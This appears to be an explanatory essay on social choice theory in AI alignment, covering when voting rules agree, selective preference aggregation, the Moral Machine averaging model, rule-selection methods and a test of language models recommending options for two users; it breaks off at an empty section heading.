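The agreement test addresses only the third of Baum's choices, the voting rule. It takes the voters and their rankings as given and checks whether the rules agree. The test could be extended to call a comparison determinate only if it holds under every reasonable choice of voters, measurements and rules. But with discount rates that far apart, the extended core would contain almost no comparison between a benefit now and a larger one later. Someone would still have to decide which choices were reasonable.

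In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum (a different Baum) and Slavkovik (2025) take the same side in the current debate. They oppose the idea that developers can avoid moral theory by having AI systems follow people's collective judgments. In their view, this moves the moral choices into the design of the procedure, where they may be harder to see. They still think collective judgment is useful if designers justify the procedure openly and people can challenge it.

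### Doing nothing is also an option

Baum and Slavkovik describe a content-moderation system that must decide whether to remove a post with the "Napalm Girl" photograph, a famous image of a naked child in the Vietnam War. In one version of the example, one consideration favours removing the post (protecting children) and one opposes it (losing a historical document). Two considerations favour leaving it up (historical value and public access) and one opposes it (the child's dignity). If the system counts the favourable considerations, it should leave the post up. If any unfavourable consideration acts as a veto, neither option is permissible.

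The system can't respond to that second result by doing nothing, because the post would then stay up. Eckersley likewise noted that a system can violate ethical constraints through inaction.

The outcome of inaction also has a place in the group's ranking. In the first example, with five voters, the rules disagree about *a* and *b*. If inaction leads to *b*, a system that refuses to choose gives the group an option that Borda ranks first and the other three rules rank second. If inaction leads to *c*, a system that does nothing because it can't decide between *a* and *b* gives the group an option it determinately likes less than *b*, since all four rules place *c* below *b*.

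A sensible minimum is therefore that the system should never pick an option if the group determinately prefers another available one, which is the standard already suggested for a partial popular will. An option can meet this standard even if no rule puts it first. If plurality and majority are the admissible rules for Burlington's three leading candidates, Kiss meets the standard, because he comes second under both, behind a different candidate each time.

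When several options remain, the system can ask someone with the authority to decide to choose one. Asking which option the group prefers would not help, because that question has no answer if the voting rules conflict. Baum and Slavkovik suggest that the person deciding might be a doctor in a hospital, or the owner of a phone that filters images. Whether language models ask in such cases has to be tested. Eckersley warned that human supervisors also overlook ethical principles and can make a series of choices with bad results. Asking also takes time, and whatever happens in the meantime is the result of inaction.

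Eckersley thought choosing at random had the advantage of not systematically favouring one objective over others. But the system has to decide whether to draw from the options or from the voting rules, and this changes the odds. For the five voters, *a* has a one-half chance if the system draws one of the two disputed options, and a three-quarters chance if it draws one of the four rules. Adding near-duplicates of Copeland's rule to the list would raise the latter chance further.

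It may be better to look for another option, like *d*, the unanimous favourite that made the disagreement about *a* and *b* irrelevant. But the search may fail, and if Borda is one of the rules, adding options can change the comparison between the old ones, as the organiser's extra drinks did for Dowding's guests.

Finally, the system can keep the status quo unless the group determinately prefers a change. Keeping the status quo can require action, as when a reservoir is filling and someone has to open the gates to keep the water level steady. The policy is cautious, but it favours whatever is already in place, so two groups with identical preferences could keep different options for ever because they started with different ones.

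### From coffee to water

A system that follows the minimum standard at every step can still make the group worse off over several steps. In Dowding's example, all nine guests prefer coffee to water. With Borda and majority as the admissible rules, the rules disagree about whether coffee ranks above beer and whether beer ranks above water.

An AI assistant has ordered coffee for the party, and the supplier offers to replace it with beer. The group doesn't determinately prefer coffee to beer, so the assistant may accept, and majority rule supports the change by five votes to four. The supplier then offers to replace the beer with water. The assistant may accept this too, and Borda supports it by 31 points to 25. The guests end up with water, although all of them prefer coffee to water.

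If the supplier next offered coffee for a small fee, the assistant would have good reason to pay, and the sequence could start again.

One repair is to have the assistant remember the options it has given up and refuse any option determinately worse than one of them. Once it has given up coffee, it refuses water. Its choice between beer and water then depends on what it gave up earlier, so another assistant that started with beer could accept the water. If several AI agents handle the order in turn, they need a shared record of the options given up. Eckersley similarly suggested that systems that learn their goals as they go might need to keep records and regret past actions.

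Planning ahead also works if the assistant can foresee the offers. It compares where each plan ends and rejects the one that leads from coffee to water. It then has to stick to the plan it chose, because the second swap will still look permissible when it is offered.

The assistant can instead pick one admissible rule the first time it meets a conflict and follow that rule from then on. With Borda it keeps the coffee, and with majority it accepts the beer and refuses the water. This is simple and prevents the decline, as long as the chosen rule ranks the options transitively. But the assistant then behaves as if it had the complete order that Eckersley wanted to avoid.

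The status-quo policy prevents the sequence too. Each change it allows is a determinate improvement, and if the core is transitive, a series of such improvements can't end with a worse outcome than it started with. The assistant would keep the coffee. If it had started with water, it would have accepted coffee but not beer.

### Creating disagreement on purpose

If a system keeps to a fallback whenever the rules disagree, people who like the fallback have a reason to make the rules disagree. Suppose the assistant has ordered tea for the nine guests and will change only to a drink they determinately prefer. Beer, the only alternative in stock, beats tea by five votes to four and by 25 Borda points to 22 on the full ballots, so the assistant should switch.

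The four theologians don't drink alcohol and already rank beer last. But if two of them falsely move tea from third place to first, tea gains four Borda points and leads beer 26 to 25. Borda now favors tea while majority rule still favors beer, so the tea stays. Removing the unavailable drinks from the ballots and recounting would prevent this, because Borda and majority rule always agree when there are only two options.

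*Manipulation Under Voting Rule Uncertainty* (Elkind and Erdélyi, 2012) studies a related problem, in which manipulators know the list of possible voting rules but not which one will be used, and want their favourite to win under all of them. For a single manipulator and most classic rules, a computer can quickly find a ballot that achieves this or show that none exists. It puts the favourite first, then fills each lower place with any candidate who would still score less than the favourite under every rule. Adding a rule that is hard to manipulate, such as instant runoff, usually makes the task hard.

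That difficulty gives little protection against a faction that only wants to block a comparison. Elkind and Erdélyi's manipulators have to succeed under every rule, but the faction has to change the result under only one, and it can choose whichever rule is easiest to manipulate.

Secrecy about the rule is a weaker defence for the same reason. In *Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method*, Holliday and Pacuit (2019) considered a hiring committee whose chair doesn't reveal which of several methods will decide. They found cases in which this reduces or removes the incentive to submit a false ranking, because a member who lies may gain under one method and lose under another. The agreement test uses all the methods at once, so someone who wants deadlock doesn't have to guess which one will decide.

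A faction can also argue about which rules belong on the list. The 18 of 55 voters who put A first can't win under Borda or majority, but if they get plurality added, the core becomes empty. Fixing the list before anyone votes makes this harder, but it doesn't restrain the designers, who may know roughly how people will vote. Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that designers could search all the ethically defensible procedures for the one that gives the result they want. Under the agreement test, they can't create a determinate preference by adding rules, since that only shrinks the core. But when the core is smaller, the fallback, which the designers also choose, determines the outcome more often.

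In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) place a more direct limit on the power to block. They ask which options a society should consent to, and allow any number to pass, including none. They give three grounds for excluding an option: too few people approve of it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

For the second ground, Dong and colleagues give each group a veto in proportion to its size. A group that makes up a share *s* of the voters can block an option if all its members disapprove of it and all prefer the same options to it, with those options making up more than a share 1 − *s* of the total. With ten options, a group of 31% can block an option if every member disapproves of it and ranks the same seven options above it. A lone objector in a large electorate usually can't block anything. Dong and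 colleagues also require that whenever an option fails, the voters or the better options responsible be identifiable. A faction therefore can't block an option anonymously, though its members can still lie about what they disapprove of.

The method doesn't rank the options that pass, and someone else makes the final choice among them. If a society also requires, say, 60% approval, it might not consent to any of the options, including doing nothing if that is one of them.

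## An algorithm that ranks only what enough people agree on

Developers who train a language model on human feedback usually ask people to pick the better of two responses, then fit a reward model that scores any response by how much such people would like it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) objects that this treats annotators as interchangeable and compresses their preferences into a single score. When annotators disagree, fitting the model aggregates their preferences, even if the developer doesn't think of it that way.

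*Selective Preference Aggregation* (Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun, 2025) proposes an algorithm that leaves contested items unranked. It sorts items into tiers and compares two items only if they are in different tiers. Whoever runs it sets a dissent parameter τ, which must be below one half. If item *i* is in a higher tier than *j*, at most a share τ of users do not prefer *i* to *j*. Indifference counts as dissent. Of the tiered rankings that respect this limit, the algorithm finds the one with the most comparisons.

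### Five users and four items

In Kadekodi and colleagues' example, all five users prefer both A and B to both C and D. Four of the five prefer A to B, and three prefer C to D. The algorithm has three steps.

1. For each ordered pair of items, it counts the users who rank *i* at least as high as *j*. If the count is more than τ times the number of users, it draws an arrow from *i* to *j*. The arrow means that *j* may not go above *i*, because that would overrule too many people.
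2. It merges cycles. If arrows lead from *i* to *j* and back to *i*, directly or through other items, none of the items on the route can go above another, so they all share a tier.
3. It sorts the tiers so that every remaining arrow points downwards.

At τ = 0, one user's preference is enough to create an arrow. Arrows therefore run both ways between A and B and between C and D, which leaves two tiers, {A, B} above {C, D}. At τ = 0.2, the one user who prefers B to A is no longer enough for an arrow, so A moves above B. At τ = 0.4, the two users who prefer D to C are no longer enough either, which gives the complete ranking A, B, C, D.

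Because τ is below one half, at least one arrow connects any two items, so the tiers can go in only one order. Only a few values of τ make a difference, and a computer can quickly find every ranking they produce. For Malkevitch's 55 voters, there are four rankings.

| Dissent limit | Tiers, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Below 32.7% (18 voters) | {A, B, C, D, E} |
| From 32.7% | {B, C, D, E}, A |
| From 47.3% (26 voters) | {D, E}, C, B, A |
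| From 49.1% (27 voters) | E, D, C, B, A |

The third row contains exactly the nine comparisons on which Borda and majority agree. Other profiles are less obliging.

### New items and missing answers

If more than half of all users support a Condorcet winner in every head-to-head contest, it is alone in the top tier once the limit is high enough. For the 55 voters, the limit must be at least 49.1%. Without such a winner, the top tier always holds at least two items. Kadekodi and colleagues suggest treating this as a reason for the group to deliberate further.

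Adding an item can merge tiers, but it never splits a tier or reverses a comparison. The new item adds arrows but removes none, so any item that could not be placed above *i* before still can't be. Borda has no such guarantee, since removing *c* from the ballots of the original five voters changed the order of *a* and *b*.

The algorithm treats a missing answer as a tie, which counts against ranking either item above the other. Any comparison it still makes will hold whatever the missing answers turn out to be. But if each user has answered only a few questions about a long list of items, the algorithm may put everything in one tier. Kadekodi and colleagues call this the main limitation of their method, and it makes the method impractical for large datasets with few answers per person.

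### Coaches, law schools and sushi

Kadekodi and colleagues compared their rankings with those of Borda, Copeland, Kemeny and a random-walk method, using five datasets. The "highest limit" in the table is the largest limit below half that makes a difference. The last two columns give the largest share of pairs that changed order in 100 trials, each of which flipped a random 10% of the individual preferences.

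| Items | Source of the rankings | Pairs compared at τ = 0 | Pairs compared at the highest limit | Reversed under Borda | Reversed under Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 basketball coaches | 100 sports journalists | 0% | 71.4% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 39 seasons of *Survivor*, a television show | 6 fans | 5.1% | 57.5% | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| 20 US law schools | 5 published rankings | 59.5% | 95.8% | 3.7% | 2.6% |
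| 175 computer science departments | 5 research fields | 0% | 4.5% | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| 10 kinds of sushi | 5,000 people in Japan | 0% | 100% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

The sushi ranking needs a limit just short of one half and contradicts 42.6% of the individual preferences. The Borda, Copeland and Kemeny rankings contradict just as many, but a plain list of ten names wouldn't show this. For the law schools, Yale and Stanford share the top tier even at the highest limit, whereas Borda and Copeland each produce a single winner. With 175 computer science departments and only five rankings, cycles put nearly all the departments in the same tier.

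None of the selective rankings reversed a pair in these trials, mainly because they lost comparisons instead. When Kadekodi and colleagues deleted a random tenth of the preferences, the highest-limit rankings typically lost every comparison they contained in four of the five datasets, all but the coaches. Someone who relied on the law school ranking would have been left with no ranking, though the deletion would not have misled them.

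### Labelling toxic conversations

Kadekodi and colleagues also tested whether their method gives better training data. In the DICES dataset, 123 people labelled 350 chatbot conversations as toxic, benign or unsure. The researchers picked five of these people at random, combined their labels in several ways, and trained a small language model on each result. They compared the models' predictions with the labels of the other 118 people. The error rate for each person is the average of two figures: the share of conversations the person called benign that the model flagged, and the share the person called toxic that it missed.

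The selective labels had an average error of 28.2% for the five annotators, against 37.8% for majority vote. For the 118 others, the model trained on selective labels had an average error of 39.9%, against 44.5% for the one trained on Borda labels. The selective model had an error of 40% or less for about 60% of the 118, compared with about 20% for the Borda or majority vote models. Random guessing would have an error of 50%, so even the best model predicted poorly what a typical person found toxic.

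This is weaker evidence for abstention than it seems. Someone who labels two conversations toxic may think one is much worse than the other, but the algorithm would treat the matching labels as a tie and count it as dissent. In this study, Kadekodi and colleagues therefore counted only people who had given the two conversations different labels. They acknowledge that the dissent parameter then loses its usual meaning. The trained model also has to label every conversation toxic or benign, so it does not abstain on the disputed ones.

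Dissent can also be a mistake. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines a hate-speech dataset with three annotators per post and suggests that majority labels make a model overconfident on the disputed posts. But it adds that a two-to-one split may mean only that one annotator misread the post.

### Dissenting voters and conflicting rules

The algorithm does not rank one option above another when too many voters dissent, while the agreement test gives no verdict when voting rules disagree. If two options split a vote 51 to 49, the test finds a determinate preference, but the algorithm with a 40% dissent limit puts both options in one tier.

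The opposite happens with the original five voters, three of whom rank *a, b, c* and two *b, c, a*. At a 40% limit the algorithm may overrule two people, so it ranks *a, b, c*. But Borda puts *b* first, so if Borda is admissible, the test finds no fact about whether the group prefers *a* to *b*.

The algorithm can also miss a preference that everyone shares. Suppose one voter ranks *x, y, z* and another ranks *z, x, y*. Both prefer *x* to *y*, which gives an arrow from *x* to *y*. The first voter's preference for *y* over *z* adds an arrow from *y* to *z*, and the second voter's preference for *z* over *x* adds one from *z* to *x*. These arrows form a cycle, so the algorithm puts all three options in one tier at every permitted limit. Borda and Copeland both rank the options *x, z, y*, so the test gives a complete group ranking when applied to those two rules.

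Kadekodi and colleagues give a similar case with two users, which is a counterexample to their statement elsewhere that the ranking at τ = 0 shows every comparison on which all users agree. The five voters are another counterexample. They all prefer *b* to *c*, but the algorithm puts *a*, *b* and *c* in one tier at any limit below 40%.

The tiers cause this, and a method can abstain without them. *Label Ranking with Abstention* (2011) describes an earlier approach that keeps each comparison whose support exceeds a threshold and leaves the other pairs unranked. With a threshold of one half, it would keep only *x* over *y* for the two voters. Because the comparisons it keeps can form a cycle, the method has to find the smallest threshold that prevents cycles and then add any comparisons that the others imply.

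There is an exact limit below which voter dissent cannot make Borda disagree with the algorithm. Suppose there are *n* options, everyone submits a strict ranking, and a share *d* of the voters prefer *y* to *x*. Each of the other voters gives *x* at least one more Borda point than *y*, while each dissenter gives *y* at most *n* − 1 more than *x*. So *x* is sure to stay ahead if

> 1 − *d* > *d*(*n* − 1), which is to say *d* < 1/*n*.

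In *Majority properties of positional social preference correspondences*, Diss and Gori (2020) prove that no positional scoring rule has a higher limit, and that no limit is low enough for plurality. Copeland never contradicts the algorithm, because an item in a higher tier beats everything in the tiers below it head to head. So if the dissent limit is under 1/*n*, every comparison the algorithm makes is in the agreed core of Borda and Copeland.

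With three options, 1/*n* is 33%, so the two methods could conflict over the five voters at 40%. With 175 options, it is less than 0.6%, and a limit that low would usually amount to requiring unanimity.

### Who sets the limit

Kadekodi and colleagues let the user set the dissent limit in advance or after looking at all the possible rankings. A funder who can fund three proposals, for example, could pick the smallest limit that puts three in the top tier. This gives the funder some control over the outcome, but less than a choice of voting rules would, because raising the limit can split a tier but can't reverse a comparison. Someone who chooses the admissible rules can get *b* over *a* from the five voters by admitting only Borda, or *a* over *b* by admitting only Copeland.

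A group with two options also has a principled way to set the limit. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, keep May's other conditions but no longer require a single switched vote to break a tie, only that added support never hurt an option. They prove that the only rules meeting these conditions require the same lead from either option and otherwise declare a tie. These rules avoid the usual complaint that a supermajority requirement favours the status quo, but they often give no verdict.

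The required lead then depends on how large a minority should be able to block a decision. In a group of 100, a 40% dissent limit lets 41 people block either option. The group can debate whether that is too many before anyone knows how people will vote.

It is harder to say which voting rules are reasonable. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) proposes a method that divides the voters at random into two groups, applies each rule to both, and picks the rule whose two rankings are expected to differ least. But someone still has to supply the list of candidate rules, and a rule can be consistent without being reasonable, since one that always ranked the options alphabetically would produce the same ranking for both groups.

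Using the dissent parameter already involves a choice of rule, because counting how many people prefer *a* to *b*, while ignoring how far apart they rank them, follows Condorcet's approach rather than Borda's. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) notes that collective disagreement has no standard definition, and that some researchers measure how much an option's position varies from person to person. If half of a group ranks *a, b, c* and the other half *c, b, a*, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. The algorithm returns a single tier in both cases, although everyone in the first case ranks *b* second.

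A percentage may also be the wrong measure when people are judging a fact. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004) compares a jury that votes 12 to 0 with one that votes 507 to 493. If the jurors judge independently, are equally reliable, and are as good at recognising guilt as innocence, the second verdict is more likely to be correct, because its lead is 14 votes rather than 12. A 40% dissent limit would accept the first verdict and reject the second. This doesn't apply to preferences, where a narrow split is still narrow however many people vote.

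Finally, the limit applies to each comparison separately, so the same people can lose every time. With a 10% limit, the same tenth of the group could disagree with every comparison in the ranking. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a different rule when it asked members of the public to propose and vote on principles for training a model. The participants fell into two opinion groups, and Anthropic kept only the statements that passed a threshold of consensus within both. The smaller group could therefore block a statement no matter how few members it had, so the way people are divided into groups matters as much as the threshold.

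## The Moral Machine and other attempts to recover a single answer

Some systems can't leave a pair of options unranked. A self-driving car whose brakes have failed may have to either hit a wall and kill its passengers or stay on course and kill pedestrians. Researchers have proposed two ways to get a single answer without having to defend one voting rule against the rest. One replaces the voters with a statistical model on which the rules agree, and the other uses the ballots to choose the rule.

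### Averaging 1.3 million people

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) uses data from the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a car with failed brakes and asks which of two outcomes they prefer. About 1.3 million people had made 18 million choices. Each outcome has 23 features, such as whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many are athletes, pregnant women or dogs.

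1. People compare pairs of outcomes.
2. The system fits a set of weights to each person's answers, one weight per feature. The weights give that person's typical score for any outcome, and the model adds random noise because people don't always answer the same way.
3. The system averages everyone's weights into a single model.
4. In an emergency, the system treats this model as an infinite electorate. Each imaginary voter scores every available outcome at its average score plus fresh noise, then ranks the outcomes by score. A voting rule picks the winner from these rankings.

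Noothigattu and colleagues meant the car to do this only when it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law didn't settle what to do. The outcome with the highest average score wins under nearly every common voting rule, so the car doesn't have to simulate any voters.

### Swap-dominance

The proof depends on a relation that Noothigattu and colleagues call swap-dominance:

> *a* swap-dominates *b* if every ranking with *a* above *b* is at least as common as the same ranking with *a* and *b* swapped.

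For *a* to swap-dominate *b* when there are three options, the ranking *a, b, c* must be at least as common as *b, a, c*; *a, c, b* at least as common as *b, c, a*; and *c, a, b* at least as common as *c, b, a*. Among the original five voters, three of whom rank *a, b, c* and two *b, c, a*, neither *a* nor *b* swap-dominates the other.

If *a* swap-dominates *b*, then any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for moving up a ballot must elect *a* whenever it elects *b*. Suppose instead that such a rule elects *b* and not *a*. Wherever a ranking with *a* above *b* has more voters than the same ranking with *a* and *b* exchanged, suppose the surplus voters switch to the second ranking. Each switch moves *b* up and *a* down, so *b* still wins and *a* still loses. But the new electorate is the old one with the names *a* and *b* exchanged, so a rule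 that treats options alike must now elect *a* and not *b*, which is a contradiction.

The result covers Copeland and every positional scoring rule, including plurality and Borda. It doesn't cover instant runoff, where an option can lose because it moved up on a ballot. But instant runoff also elects an option that swap-dominates all the others, ties aside, because that option has at least as many first places as any other in every round.

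In the simulated electorate, an option with a higher average score always swap-dominates one with a lower score, because the noise follows the same bell curve for every option. Borda and Copeland therefore both rank the options by average score. Their agreed core orders every pair of options except exact ties, and removing one option never changes the order of the others.

### Five voters and their average

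The example with five voters shows where this agreement comes from. Suppose the system gives each voter's first choice a score of 2, the second 1 and the last 0. The averages are 1.2 for *a*, 1.4 for *b* and 0.4 for *c*, so every rule just mentioned elects *b*. With the amount of noise Noothigattu and colleagues use, 58% of the simulated voters prefer *b* to *a*, though only 40% of the real voters do.

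Averaging evenly spaced scores gives the Borda count divided by the number of voters, so the system has in effect chosen Borda in step 3. The rules agree in step 4 because averaging has already removed the real disagreement. If the three voters who rank *a* first had scores of 3, 1 and 0 instead, *a* would win under every rule, with an average score of 1.8 to 1.4. The result depends on how strong the model estimates each person's preferences to be. Moral Machine users made only about 14 comparisons each, which Noothigattu and colleagues concede may be too few for accurate individual models.

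In a test on 3,000 sets of outcomes, the averaged model chose the same winner as Borda applied to the models of individual people in 98.2% of cases with two outcomes and 95.1% with ten. With two outcomes, Borda is the same as majority rule, so the first figure is good evidence that averaging seldom overruled the majority of modelled voters. The second figure is weaker evidence of agreement between rules, because averaging and Borda also match for the five voters, for whom plurality and Copeland pick a different winner.

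Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a mixture of several models might be more accurate than one average. For the five voters, one model could represent the three who rank *a* first and another the two who rank *b* first. With the scores of 2, 1 and 0, Copeland then elects *a*, which 51% of the simulated voters prefer to *b*, while Borda still elects *b*. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't apply to mixtures.

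The single average is easier to defend if people disagree mostly by mistake. If everyone shares roughly the same values but answers carelessly, averaging cancels their errors, and the noise in the model represents those errors. If people want different things, the average may describe nobody.

### Two opposed groups

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied averaging when a majority and a minority each have one fixed set of weights. They found that the minority wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population. In their geometric model, a 40% minority that agrees with the majority on half of all random dilemmas wins 37% of the disputes over the other half. If the groups agree on only a sixth of the dilemmas, the minority wins 26% of the disputes.

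The averaged model sides with the minority in 37% of the disputed cases. Feffer and colleagues object that this is too little, but under the agreement test it is too much. Each dilemma has two options, so majority rule is the only rule that meets May's conditions, and the group determinately prefers what the 60% majority prefers. One can still argue that a minority should win some of the time for the sake of fairness across many decisions, but that doesn't make the minority's choice the one the group prefers.

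The minority may lose its share of influence when people vote strategically, because the majority can exaggerate its weights to cancel out the minority's. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever neither group can gain by changing the weights it reports, the majority wins every dispute. Choosing one person's weights at random would give the minority its proportional share and remove the incentive to lie, but it would leave a serious decision to chance.

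### Two weaker forms of dominance

Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, extended the theorem with two weaker relations that follow from swap-dominance. These are the head-to-head majority and position dominance, the relation in the earlier test with top-*k* counts. If majorities put all the options in one consistent order, a long list of Condorcet-style rules elects the top option. If position dominance puts them all in one order, every scoring rule that gives fewer points for each lower place elects the top option in that order.

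For many common kinds of random noise, the two orders are the same. Fioravanti and colleagues regard this convergence as a justification for the option chosen, and note that a designer can cite the good properties of all these rules in its favour. But they also give an electorate where the two orders differ. With eleven voters, it is:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | *a, b, c* |
| 2 | *b, a, c* |
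| 3 | *b, c, a* |
| 2 | *c, a, b* |

Here *a* beats both *b* and *c* by six votes to five. But *b* has five first places to *a*'s four, and nine places in the top two to *a*'s eight, so every scoring rule elects *b*. A model like the Moral Machine system's, which gives each alternative an average score plus noise, could not produce this electorate, because it would make the majority order and the scoring order agree. A designer who fits such a model to these eleven people will find that the rules agree whatever the people think. That agreement therefore can't justify the choice without separate evidence that the model fits.

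Similar models are common in language-model training. The Bradley–Terry–Luce model is a standard way to turn people's comparisons of responses into a reward function. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* shows that this model and broad generalisations of it violate basic axioms of social choice.

### Choosing the rule by splitting the voters

*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, by Berker, Armstrong, Conitzer and Shah, leaves the voters as they are and looks for the rule whose result would change least if someone collected the ballots again. It uses the random splits described earlier. For each split, a rule gets 1 point for every pair of options it ranks in opposite orders in the two groups and ½ for every pair it ties in either group. The method picks the rule with the lowest average score over all splits.

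Take ten times the original electorate, so that 30 voters rank *a, b, c* and 20 rank *b, c, a*. One possible split is:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Voters with *a, b, c* | 17 | 13 |
| Voters with *b, c, a* | 8 | 12 |
| Plurality | *a, b, c* | *a, b, c* |
| Copeland | *a, b, c* | *a, b, c* |
| Borda | *a, b, c* (34, 33, 8) | *b, a, c* (37, 26, 12) |

On this split Borda scores 1 and the others score 0. Over all possible splits, plurality averages 0.16, while Copeland and Borda each average about a third. The method therefore picks plurality, which elects *a*. Plurality does better than Copeland partly because it uses less information. Nobody ranks *c* first, so plurality keeps *a* above *c* even in a group where most voters prefer *c* to *a*.

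Berker and colleagues also applied the method to 25 American elections held under instant runoff between 2008 and 2012, with four to 25 candidates each. In 21 of them, at least one rule had no disagreement over ten random splits, but it was not always the same rule. Instant runoff was the least consistent rule in some elections. Berker and colleagues conclude that different rules suit different elections, and they think a fixed method of choosing the rule would make it harder for an incumbent to change the rules for personal advantage.

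### Consistency and correctness

Where there is a true ranking to find, consistency can be good evidence of accuracy. Berker and colleagues simulated 100 voters who gave noisy reports of a true ranking of 100 items. For each of two standard kinds of noise, the rule known to be the best estimator was the most consistent and the closest to the truth. Peer review may be a real example, since two panels that reach different verdicts on the same paper can't both be right about its quality.

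For preferences, consistency shows only that the result doesn't depend much on which voters took part. Suppose the electorate grows to 30,000 voters with *a, b, c* and 20,000 with *b, c, a*. Almost any random split now gives each group close to 15,000 of the first kind and 10,000 of the second. Borda puts *b* first in both groups, while plurality and Copeland put *a* first in both, so all three rules are almost perfectly consistent even though they don't all pick the same winner. With this many voters, sampling error is too small for the method to separate the rules, so the choice between them depends on a tie-breaking order.

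Berker and colleagues require a rule to treat all options and all voters alike, which excludes rules that ignore the voters, such as alphabetical order. The half-point for ties penalises a rule that declares everything tied. But a rule that ranked options from the *lowest* Borda score to the highest would pass both safeguards and be exactly as consistent as Borda. Excluding it requires a further condition, such as unanimity.

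Berker and colleagues also prove some limits on any method of picking rules from ballots. They consider three plausible requirements:

- If every voter's ranking is reversed, the method should pick the reversed scoring rule, so plurality gives way to the rule that counts last places.
- If only the first places on the ballots carry information, it should pick plurality.
- If it picks the same rule for two separate electorates, it should pick that rule for the two combined.

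No method that treats voters alike can meet all three requirements, and Berker and colleagues' method fails the third. Another theorem shows that under every method that treats voters alike and meets the first requirement, an option can end up worse off because voters moved it up their ballots. The move can change which rule the method picks, so this can happen even if moving up could never hurt the option under any single rule on the list. Finally, deciding whether any scoring rule agrees perfectly with itself on a given split is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. In practice, Berker and colleagues try a limited number of splits and search for good scoring rules.

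### Sorting questions before counting votes

A third proposal concerns which questions should go to a vote at all. Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argued that developers should use social choice theory to combine conflicting human feedback. Lin and Gan (2026), in *Alignment Needs Rule-Class Routing Before Preference Learning*, agree that the theory is relevant but think its impossibility theorems show the limits of aggregation. In their view, aggregation can help where the public largely agrees, but it can't determine which questions are suitable for aggregation.

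The "rules" in their title are rules for an AI system's behaviour, not voting rules. They propose sorting these rules into three classes before training. Public prohibitions are suitable for aggregation. Matters of reasonable disagreement would get a default that users can change. Rules that protect rights or vulnerable users would become fixed constraints, with a way to appeal. Developers would also have to state who has the authority to sort the rules.

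Letting users choose avoids the need for a single answer when their choices mainly affect themselves, as with how formally an assistant writes. It works less well for self-driving cars, because a passenger's setting could decide whether a pedestrian dies. The agreement test could help identify questions with a determinate answer, but it doesn't show which of those questions a majority has the right to settle, since voting rules might agree on a policy that violates someone's rights.

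### The cost of abstaining

Someone who accepts the agreement test can use Berker and colleagues' method to decide the pairs on which the admissible rules disagree. If the method picks one of those rules, that rule's ranking contains every comparison in the agreed core. Deciding the disputed pairs this way does not reveal what the group prefers.

The averaged Moral Machine model has no such guarantee, as the example of the two opposed groups shows. Its designers could use it to choose among options that pass the agreement test. Before release, they could also apply several rules to the models of individual people, as Noothigattu and colleagues did with the Borda rule, and publish how often the rules conflict.

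A critic can reply that checking whether voting rules agree doesn't help a car that is about to crash. The car has a fraction of a second to decide, nobody to ask, and no neutral way to abstain, since staying on course also kills someone. Noothigattu and colleagues want ethical and legal principles to constrain the system where people can specify them, with the averaged model as a fallback so that the system can always decide. A defender of the test can accept this fallback and object only to the claim that society preferred the result, though the critic would consider that a small gain for the work of checking every rule.

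Abstaining is less of a problem when there is time to ask someone. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a related system for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends donated food to hundreds of organisations. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff supplied the preferences, many of them answering up to 100 comparisons. If the rules disagree about which of two food pantries should receive a donation, a staff member could decide. But with so many options and so few voters, conflicts could be frequent, and asking staff to settle each one would give them back much of the work the system was meant to save.

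## A test of three language models when two rules conflict

Before a system can refer a disputed choice to people, it has to detect that reasonable rules disagree. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tests whether language models detect such disagreement when two people want to choose something together. The August 2026 study covers GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since.

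Each model received two users' ratings of five options and a request to recommend one. Du took two rules from research on group recommender systems, which suggest things such as films and restaurants to several people together. The sum rule picks the option with the highest total rating. The minimum rule, known in that field as Least Misery, picks the option whose lower rating is highest.

The top two rows below show one of Du's profiles, in which the asker is the user talking to the model. This report adds the product and maximum rules. Masthoff's *Group modeling* describes both among ten ways of choosing television programmes for a group.

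| | A | B | C | D | E | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asker's rating | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | |
| Other user's rating | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 | |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 | C |
| Minimum | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | D |
| Product | 0 | 8 | 9 | 16 | 4 | D |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 | C |

If the sum and minimum rules are admissible, it is indeterminate whether the pair prefers C or D. The core contains five comparisons: D over A, B and E, and both B and C over A. Adding the product rule keeps all five, but two of the three rules now rank D above C. Anyone who followed the majority of rules would switch from a tie to D, then back to a tie when the maximum rule was added.

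As with Suzy's and Bill's health scores, shifting the scale can change which option has the larger product. If every rating were 4 points higher, C would beat D by 65 to 64.

Including the maximum rule shrinks the core to two comparisons, C over A and D over E, because it ties A, B and D. It ties A with D even though the asker prefers D and the other user rates them equally. That isn't a reason to exclude only the maximum rule, because the minimum rule has the same fault. It ties B with E even though the asker prefers B and the other user rates them equally.

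### Who may choose the rule

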